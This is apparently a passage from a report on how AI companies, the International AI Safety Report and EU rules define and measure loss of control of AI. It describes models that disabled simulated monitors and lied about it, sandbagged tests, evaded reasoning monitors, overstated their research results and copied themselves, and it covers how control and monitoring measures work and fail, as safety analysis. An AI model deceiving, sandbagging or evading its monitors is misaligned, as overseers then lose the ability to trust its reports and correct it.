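- It produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. OpenAI's example is a speed-up to just four weeks.

OpenAI calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. By the time progress has run at five times its former speed for several months, a company may have gone through several generations of models. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of a ninefold effective scaleup per year, a full year at five times the speed would produce about a 59,000-fold scaleup (9⁵), compared with 81-fold (9²) at double the speed. A model that tripled the speed of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's lagging indicator, though the companies measure from different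 baselines.

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model from theft, but the self-improvement category requires no safeguards against the model itself. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The forum essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them.

Replication moved to a new and weaker list of Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that the list included abilities to conceal capabilities, evade safeguards and prevent shutdowns. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication resembled METR's, but the model must also commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, and do all this without abilities that OpenAI already tracks. The last condition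 excludes a lot, because in the tests of whole replication chains, models spread mainly by hacking, which OpenAI tracks under cybersecurity.

OpenAI explained that the threat models for replication were not mature enough. To become a Tracked Category, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep a company from working on vague fears. They also exclude dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, and some routes to loss of control may remain unmeasurable until they happen.

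OpenAI also requires some safeguards against misalignment under other categories. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs them before large-scale internal use, because it might break out of the systems that contain and monitor it. OpenAI also lists long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction, as a Research Category. In response, it proposes to require a safeguards report on misalignment for any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

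OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Harm can therefore meet this definition without threatening humanity's survival.

OpenAI has a second document for meeting its legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names loss of control directly, defining it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It has three tiers:

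| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks reliably, but below the level of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow cases where testers prompt it heavily |
| 2 | Do sustained, complex work roughly as well as an expert | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects, and work alone for long periods | Monitors cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

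These tiers are much closer to the ordinary meaning of loss of control than a measure of research speed is. But OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and sets no separate duties for individual tiers. Its general rule is that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI itself judges acceptable.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

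Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. It defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model might pose a severe risk without extra precautions. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware, which was close to the idea of replication from the year before. Two further levels covered machine-learning research. A model would reach the first if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the second if it could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

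DeepMind's February 2025 version dropped the autonomy level and revised the two levels for AI research. The lower one now concerned a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The higher one was the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. That is a less demanding threshold than Anthropic's current one, which requires a model to be able to replace the entire research staff, though a model able to replace any team could perhaps replace them all. DeepMind recommended a security level for each, with the stricter one for full automation.

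This version also set two levels of "instrumental reasoning" for models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control without further precautions. DeepMind proposed using an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level if DeepMind cannot rule this out even with the monitor in place. DeepMind left the response to the second level to future research.

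In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind tested models for these abilities with eleven challenges on understanding their own circumstances and five on getting around oversight. They found no concerning levels of either ability in the models of the time. Such results can support a safety argument, because if a model cannot scheme without getting caught, its developer does not need to know whether it would try. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and it assumes that a model does not hide its ability during the test.

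In September 2025, the third version of DeepMind's framework linked research ability to misalignment more explicitly. DeepMind warned that models able to accelerate AI research were likely to become part of AI development, where they might act without direction. It extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research levels. Earlier reviews had focused on public releases, which makes sense for misuse but could come too late for a model that endangers its own developer.

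### How the companies judged recent models

In early 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its entry-level research threshold. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so a high score could no longer distinguish a useful assistant from a model that could replace a researcher.

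Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Their views are useful because they worked with the model every day, but the sample is small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, a unanimous result would be compatible with about 17 per cent of their colleagues disagreeing. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the answer.

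People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they were actually 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown doesn't show what they can do now. The programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys about productivity.

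Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone. It had promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. This seems a good response to an uncertain measurement, since the precaution no longer depended on a close judgment about the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new threshold concerned a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which is considerably harder to reach than automating an entry-level job.

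OpenAI rated its newest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level, and OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. By OpenAI's criteria, then, it had a model in November 2026 that was at least as useful to each of its researchers as a mid-career engineer.

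OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released with the models to describe their testing, has separate sections on evaluations for Critical abilities in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has a section on evaluations for High and one on "additional informational assessments", but none labeled Critical. This may be because the Critical level depends on an observed acceleration, which no test of a single model can show directly. The leading indicator for Critical, a superhuman research scientist, would need its own test.

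OpenAI has already responded to a possible Critical rating, though in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported that it had determined on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under stricter security, while many other workloads waited for better protection.

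The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. OpenAI instead slowed down, wrote new requirements, and restarted work that met them. It later reported on its preparations for a safe release and the remaining risks. The system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September, 27 days after the Critical determination. The framework permits this because OpenAI decides which safeguards are enough. The Critical rating caused costly delays, but they were much shorter than "halt" might suggest.

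The new safeguards apply to loss of control as well as hacking. During monitored work, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework after finding that it needed a broader approach.

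### How much AI research can AI do?

The ratings suggest that AI is already a valuable assistant in AI research. Evidence on whether it can take over the work is more mixed, and much of it comes from tests of only one skill, inventing something new.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it reported that after experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

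This was one problem, and a hard one, since the human method was presumably the best of many ideas researchers had tried. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have failed. Still, Anthropic's threshold requires a model to replace the whole research staff, including whoever has the best ideas. The overstated write-ups are a problem for safety as well as for science, because a company that lets models report on their own experiments needs those reports to be accurate.

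*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The agents could do the work that takes many hours, but failed at deciding what would count as a good answer. Two questions are too few to generalise from, although the result fits Epoch AI's.

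A division of labour like this limits how much AI can accelerate research. Suppose that coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55 per cent as long, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. If the other half is largely waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, even an infinitely fast coder could only double the speed.

In October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company reported no significant acceleration of its own AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. If this account is right, DeepMind had not reached a threshold defined by a substantial acceleration.

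Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He used the term for AI helping to build its successors, which is a much weaker idea than runaway acceleration. AI could be a major source of progress while the overall pace stays on the old trend, a case that Anthropic's version 3.4 excludes. The situation may also have changed in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken less precisely in an interview than the laboratory would when reporting a measurement. A public threshold is of limited use if outsiders can't tell from the company's own statements which of these is true.

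In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that model capabilities have grown in recent years mainly through better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

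If algorithms are the main source of progress, automating the search for better ones could have a very large effect. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to try out their ideas. Automated researchers might therefore produce far more ideas than anyone can test. The biggest disagreement about runaway self-improvement is probably over how much limited computing power would slow them down, and the existing evidence does not settle it.

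The finding also makes the thresholds harder for outsiders to check. Applying Anthropic's criterion requires showing that a doubling in progress came from automated research rather than from more chips or staff. Only the companies have the figures needed to separate the effect of more chips from that of better methods. Outsiders who overestimate the computing power behind a model will credit too much of its improvement to chips and too little to methods.

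### Adding propensity to the test

Most of these thresholds concern capability. Companies consider propensity mainly at the next step, when they have to show that a capable model is safe. OpenAI accepts several kinds of argument that a potentially misaligned model is safe, for example that it consistently follows instructions, that monitors would catch harmful actions, or that it has no access to the tools it would need for them. Only the first argument depends on the model's propensity.

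OpenAI defines two of its Research Categories by "ability and propensity". One is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or writing flaws into safety code. The other is sandbagging, which means performing differently in a safety test than in real use. If testers find sandbagging, OpenAI proposes using better testing methods or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Sandbagging matters for every other threshold because a model that deliberately fails its tests could stay below all of them.

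Recent tests examine propensity more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model respects warnings, whether it declines to exploit a vulnerability left as bait, and how it behaves in realistic workplaces. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive AI, also carried out external alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the newer system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

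In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine capability and propensity in a single number. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, the capability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, on the theory that loss of control requires all three. A model with strong abilities but almost no misaligned motive would therefore get a low score, whereas a threshold for capability alone would treat it as dangerous.

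They then ran each model through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a monitor missed it. The models' average failure rates correlated strongly with their scores (0.84). Capability alone did not explain the pattern, because GPT-5.2 failed relatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often, despite similar capabilities.

The correlation of 0.84 comes from only 13 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not really independent. The researchers also built their scenarios from the same components as the score, which makes a good match more likely. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was lower, at 0.57. The study supports the claim that capability thresholds leave something out more strongly than the claim that this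 score would predict a real loss of control.

### Companies as their own examiners

A common objection to all these frameworks is that each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rules. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum essay, argued that companies with huge commercial interests in continuing should not certify themselves. By its count, the system card for GPT-5.5 listed several outside evaluators each for biology and cybersecurity, including government institutes, but none for self-improvement.

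According to the essay, OpenAI also never defines a "superhuman research scientist". Models already outperform people at some research tasks, so without a definition OpenAI could always decide that a model's superiority was too narrow to count. This is a serious weakness in a threshold that is supposed to halt development. The numerical alternative is clearer, but it takes months to observe.

The revisions partly support the critics. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It downgraded replication, replaced the entry-level research threshold and withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, but it also added regular Risk Reports and a threshold for sabotage that takes propensity into account. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks and demoted replication, but it also set out more detailed safeguards against misaligned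 models.

Anthropic's main reply is that nobody yet knows enough to set good rules in advance. Its own record shows how quickly precise rules become burdensome. In 2024 it admitted to completing one set of evaluations three days late, and to changing its autonomy tests when the policy arguably required a formal update first. Some tests had also omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Critics might reasonably conclude that a company that missed some of its own requirements should have less flexibility.

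Anthropic has also given outsiders a larger role. Its policy requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements but cannot block a decision. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Unless the trust requests one, a review still depends on Anthropic's own finding that the model crossed the threshold.

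OpenAI promises outside testing when it considers this warranted and good testing is "available and feasible". An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees them. Before lowering its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, OpenAI must confirm that the rival did so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

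When OpenAI introduced that clause, Fortune (2025) reported that some experts commended the company for voluntarily publishing its updated framework, while others were critical. The reasoning behind the clause is that holding back achieves little if the danger already exists. This is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival company's model may gain little from a second one, but a second misaligned model is another system that could escape its operators' control.

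All three companies now make some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do. DeepMind has warned since February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses its research threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither condition is met in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says that it would still strongly consider a pause in that case. It also argues that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

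On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request goes further than any company's threshold, because a company that finds its own model too dangerous can stop only its own development. Setting an international pace would also require a measurement that competitors trust, but so far each company measures the automation of its research differently.

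## The International AI Safety Report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds only for their own models, and they describe the danger differently. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task), is the closest thing governments have to a shared account of it. Every edition has had a section on loss of control, alongside sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons and job losses.

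### Who writes it

The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the report in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government runs its secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 and had 75 contributors. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96.

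Two short "key updates" followed in autumn 2025. The first covered new capabilities and how they affected the risks. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) then produced the second full edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), it appeared on 3 February, in time for a summit in India.

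More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to an advisory panel of government nominees, to senior academics, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of such warnings. Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 draft.

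Members of the advisory panel could have their disagreements with the interim edition printed at the back, but only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. Seoighe found the tone too negative and worried that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did.

The 2026 panel has nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The US government, which has the most power over the leading AI companies, nominated a Commerce Department official for the first two editions but did not take part in the third, although American researchers and companies did.

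None of the editions recommends a policy, and a disclaimer states that the text does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. This probably makes it easier for so many governments to take part. It also means that the report imposes no duties, so a mention of human extinction in it is much weaker evidence of official concern than the same words would be in a law.

### How the definition changed

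| Edition | What loss of control means | Systems of the time | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | No significant risk | Catastrophic harm to humans |
| First, January 2025 | In hypothetical future scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | Unable to undermine human control, with rudimentary forms of some relevant abilities | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity |
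| Second, February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" | Early signs of relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow loss of control | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity |

The 2025 definition depends on whether people know how to regain control, and the 2026 definition on how costly regaining it would be. Suppose a self-copying agent has spread through the world's data centres, and engineers know they could remove it by shutting down every data centre for a month. The path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly, so only the 2026 definition applies. Now suppose the operators of another agent lose control of it and don't know how to regain it for two days, until somebody finds a simple fix. This case meets only the 2025 definition, and only for those two days.

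Neither definition is stricter in every case, and the 2026 edition doesn't quantify "extremely costly". The change may not have been fully deliberate, since the 2026 executive summary still has the old wording. Both definitions set a high bar. Ignoring an instruction and deleting some files would not qualify an agent under either one, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly separate such present-day misbehaviour from the scenarios they have in mind.

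Extinction became more prominent in the report after the interim edition. The interim section on loss of control quoted the 2023 extinction statement but noted that it did not explicitly mention loss of control. Eight months later, the 2025 edition listed loss of control among the concerns that had led people to sign the statement. Both full editions mentioned extinction in the key information box at the start of the section, as an outcome that some experts take seriously.

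The first two editions balanced this with a comparison to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The 2026 section omits the comparison and focuses on severe scenarios. The argument linking an uncontrolled system to human extinction is still thin, however. The 2025 edition acknowledged that researchers had described the pathways only in general terms, and the 2026 edition lists the lack of detailed threat models as a gap in the evidence.

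### Three conditions

In the 2025 edition, loss of control requires that AI systems be able to undermine human control and that they use that ability. The 2026 edition adds a third requirement, an environment that gives them the opportunity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) had made a similar point a few months earlier, warning about combining advanced capabilities with high-stakes uses in critical sectors.

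Capability has the most evidence. Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant abilities, including deception, persuasion, replication and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, for example to work out that it is being tested. The 2025 list had ten, including AI development and offensive hacking, which companies now treat as especially dangerous. Oddly, the newer list omits these two, though the surrounding text mentions both.

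Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored unusually low on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. But the behaviour did not appear consistently outside the laboratory, and the models usually failed in basic ways or were detected.

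The International AI Safety Report judged that AI agents were further from two other abilities, working alone for long periods and surviving attempts to shut them down. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but they lost track of longer ones. The judgment about surviving shutdown relied partly on RepliBench scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were both old models by February 2026.

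The second condition is propensity. A person could direct a system to undermine human control, but the International AI Safety Report considers misalignment the more common concern and describes two main causes. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. One agent was trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

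The 2025 edition explains how misgeneralisation could combine with situational awareness. A dog that gets told off for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off it only when its owner is at home. A model could similarly learn to behave well only when people are watching, and tests would then be falsely reassuring. The edition describes this as a theoretical possibility, with little evidence on how likely it was in practice.

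The first two editions also discussed a mathematical argument that most goals would give an AI agent a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and its goal ranks the ten at random. Nine times out of ten, the top-ranked state is one it can reach only by staying on, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. By the same reasoning, it has a reason to acquire money and computing power, because they keep more options open.

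The argument's weak point is the random ranking, because developers don't pick goals at random and can train a model to accept being switched off. It is also unclear whether today's models have goals in the sense the mathematics requires. The 2026 section drops the argument and relies on experiments instead, which seems an improvement.

Evidence on whether misalignment gets worse with capability is mixed. More capable systems seem more likely to find and exploit flaws in the feedback they receive. But training with human feedback has greatly reduced some kinds of bad behaviour, such as offensive replies, and a wider range of training examples usually makes systems generalise better.

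The third condition, the environment, covers how critical the systems around the AI are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. The International AI Safety Report predicts that competition will push companies and governments to grant more access sooner. It gives little data on this condition, such as how many agents already have access to critical systems. People control this condition most directly, since a company can withhold a password from a model even if it doesn't know how to remove a hidden goal from it.

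Loss of control requires all three conditions to hold at once. Like the steps of replication, the conditions are probably not independent, so needing all three may not make loss of control very unlikely. A more capable model is more useful, so people give it more access, and it is also better at exploiting flaws in its training.

### What has changed since

The field has moved faster than the report's publishing schedule. The first full edition was completed on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were much better than those of any earlier model. Bengio added a note advising readers to take these results into account when reading the risk assessments.

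The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and later results have made several of its judgements out of date. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although the edition's half-hour figure was for tasks that models complete reliably, which is a stricter standard. The edition described models as able to carry out only parts of the replication process. Models have since completed the whole process in Palisade's tests, though only against deliberately vulnerable servers.

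Testing has also become harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes Apollo Research's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. The model remarked that it might be in a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had warned of this problem, which in this case undermined a safety assessment of a leading model.

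The biggest change is that the evidence no longer comes mainly from laboratories. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio, who also co-chairs the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions "came together" outside the laboratory.

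By the 2026 definition, this was still not loss of control, because people stopped the agents and doing so was far from extremely costly. Bengio's own language has varied. On 9 September, *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) called the recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control, which implies that it had not happened yet. A week later, The Korea Times (2026) quoted him making a stronger claim in the headline *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*. The two statements are compatible if losing control is a gradual process, but the report's definition describes only the end of that process.

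### Experts who disagree

The report's interim edition described three groups of experts who disagreed about loss of control: those who found it implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who considered it unlikely but so severe that it deserved attention. The 2025 edition changed the third group's "low-likelihood" risk to a "modest-likelihood" one. The 2026 edition describes only two groups, those who find loss of control implausible and those who think it likely enough to merit attention, and no longer lists experts who think it will probably happen as a separate group.

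None of the three sections gives the number of experts in each camp or the probabilities they have in mind. "Likely enough to merit attention" could mean 1 per cent or 60 per cent, and a government might reasonably respond very differently to the two. The interim edition gave a fair reason for this vagueness: researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood. A survey would at least have shown how opinion was divided, though it could not have settled who was right.

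The camps disagree mainly about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. Some sceptics think AI will never develop the necessary abilities. Others think it might, but that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The second view is easier to test, and the agents that evaded monitoring in 2026 are evidence against it, though people did eventually catch them.

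People who consider the risk small but worth acting on base their argument on its severity. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. A critic can reply that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and that multiplying a guess by an enormous number can justify almost anything. The International AI Safety Report does not take a side. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose useless or harmful measures if they act early but may be too late if they wait for proof.

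### Loss of control as a malfunction

The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. All three editions put loss of control under malfunctions. In the 2026 edition, the only other section in that group covers reliability and comes a few pages before the discussion of possible human extinction. The reliability examples include chatbots that cited nonexistent court cases and one that invented a discount fare for bereaved passengers.

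Classifying loss of control as a malfunction has advantages. Engineers can work on a malfunction without deciding whether a machine has intentions or feelings. The International AI Safety Report, for example, defines deception by its effect on people's beliefs and makes no assumption about consciousness. The classification is also a form of riskification, since it lets officials use familiar methods such as limiting permissions, monitoring, and testing a system in a closed setting before wide release.

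*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) takes the engineering approach further by comparing the views of AI safety practitioners and existential risk researchers with those of engineers who work on safety-critical systems. STAMP and STPA treat an accident as a failure to control a whole system, including the people who run it, and not just as a broken component. An operator who ignores an alarm is therefore as much a part of the failure as the model that triggered it.

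The report's term "malfunction" suggests that something is broken, but a dangerous AI system might be working very well. Reliability problems, such as invented court cases, tend to shrink as AI improves. The risk of losing control tends to grow, because better models are also better at evading monitoring. An official who thinks of both as malfunctions might expect ordinary product improvement to fix both.

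The category also poorly fits cases where people give up control on purpose. The 2025 edition quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. It warns that without adequate safeguards, one motivated person could tell a sufficiently capable system to resist interference and ignore any later order to stop. The 2026 edition adds that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions. It covers deliberate loss of control in one short paragraph, and its chapter on malicious use has no section on the subject.

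People could also hand over power gradually, without any system resisting them. The 2025 edition called this "passive" loss of control. A company might let AI make more and more of its decisions because its competitors do, until nobody there understands the decisions well enough to overrule them. Nothing has malfunctioned, and each step may have been sensible. A footnote in the 2026 section excludes this scenario and refers readers to a section on human autonomy under systemic risks. That section is partly about how AI affects individuals, for example by weakening their critical thinking, which is a different problem from a government losing the ability to run its own affairs.

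### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore hosted a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical safety research. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) built on the International AI Safety Report and divided the work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It treated loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate research area.

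A second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They took part as individuals, so the result doesn't commit their employers to anything. Like the report, it leaves policy recommendations out. But it does translate the research into seven areas of interest to policymakers, one of which is loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development. Casper and Mindermann list these tasks, among others:

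- Design tests that still work when a model knows it is in a test and may hide what it can do.
- Measure both the capabilities and the propensities that undermine control, and define red lines that testers can apply.
- Check that AI systems supervising other AI systems are themselves trustworthy.
- Keep models' written reasoning honest and readable, so that people can monitor it.
- Build AI systems that do not act on their own but can judge, and block, an agent's proposed actions.

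The third task matters in practice because developers already use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and a flaw in the overseer could hide a flaw in the model it checks. Casper and Mindermann also warn, unusually for a research agenda, that methods for supervising very capable systems may encourage companies to build systems that people can't monitor. In that case, safety research could make things worse.

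The last task is close to Bengio's own work. He sat on the steering committee in Singapore and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build trustworthy AI. According to The Korea Times, LawZero has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. Bengio therefore chairs the main scientific review while favouring a particular solution, though that solution may well be good.

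The Singapore agenda keeps the 2025 "no clear path" definition but covers more ways that loss of control could happen. It includes people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents, and mentions existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. It also includes the gradual transfer of economic, cultural and political influence to AI. These routes are easy to miss under the "malfunctions" heading, but the agenda treats them as research subjects alongside the others.

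Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the work is immature, calling the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers also can't complete some of the tasks alone. For example, giving outside authorities a secure way to know when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold requires a regulator to have set that threshold.

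## The European Union's Code of Practice

In the European Union, a regulator can ask an AI company how it guards against loss of control and can fine it for neglecting the risk. This power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which has taken effect in stages since August 2024. The Act mentions control only briefly, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models that follow the code must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control.

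### Control in the AI Act

The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The International AI Safety Report uses this phrase for the effects of widespread AI use on society, but Article 3(65) of the Act gives it a different meaning. Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
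- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on the model.

The first condition may exclude some loss-of-control risks. The Qwen model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's demonstration was far from the most advanced of its time. If modest models can copy themselves like this, the risk is arguably no longer specific to the most advanced ones, and the developer of a small self-copying model may have no duty to address it.

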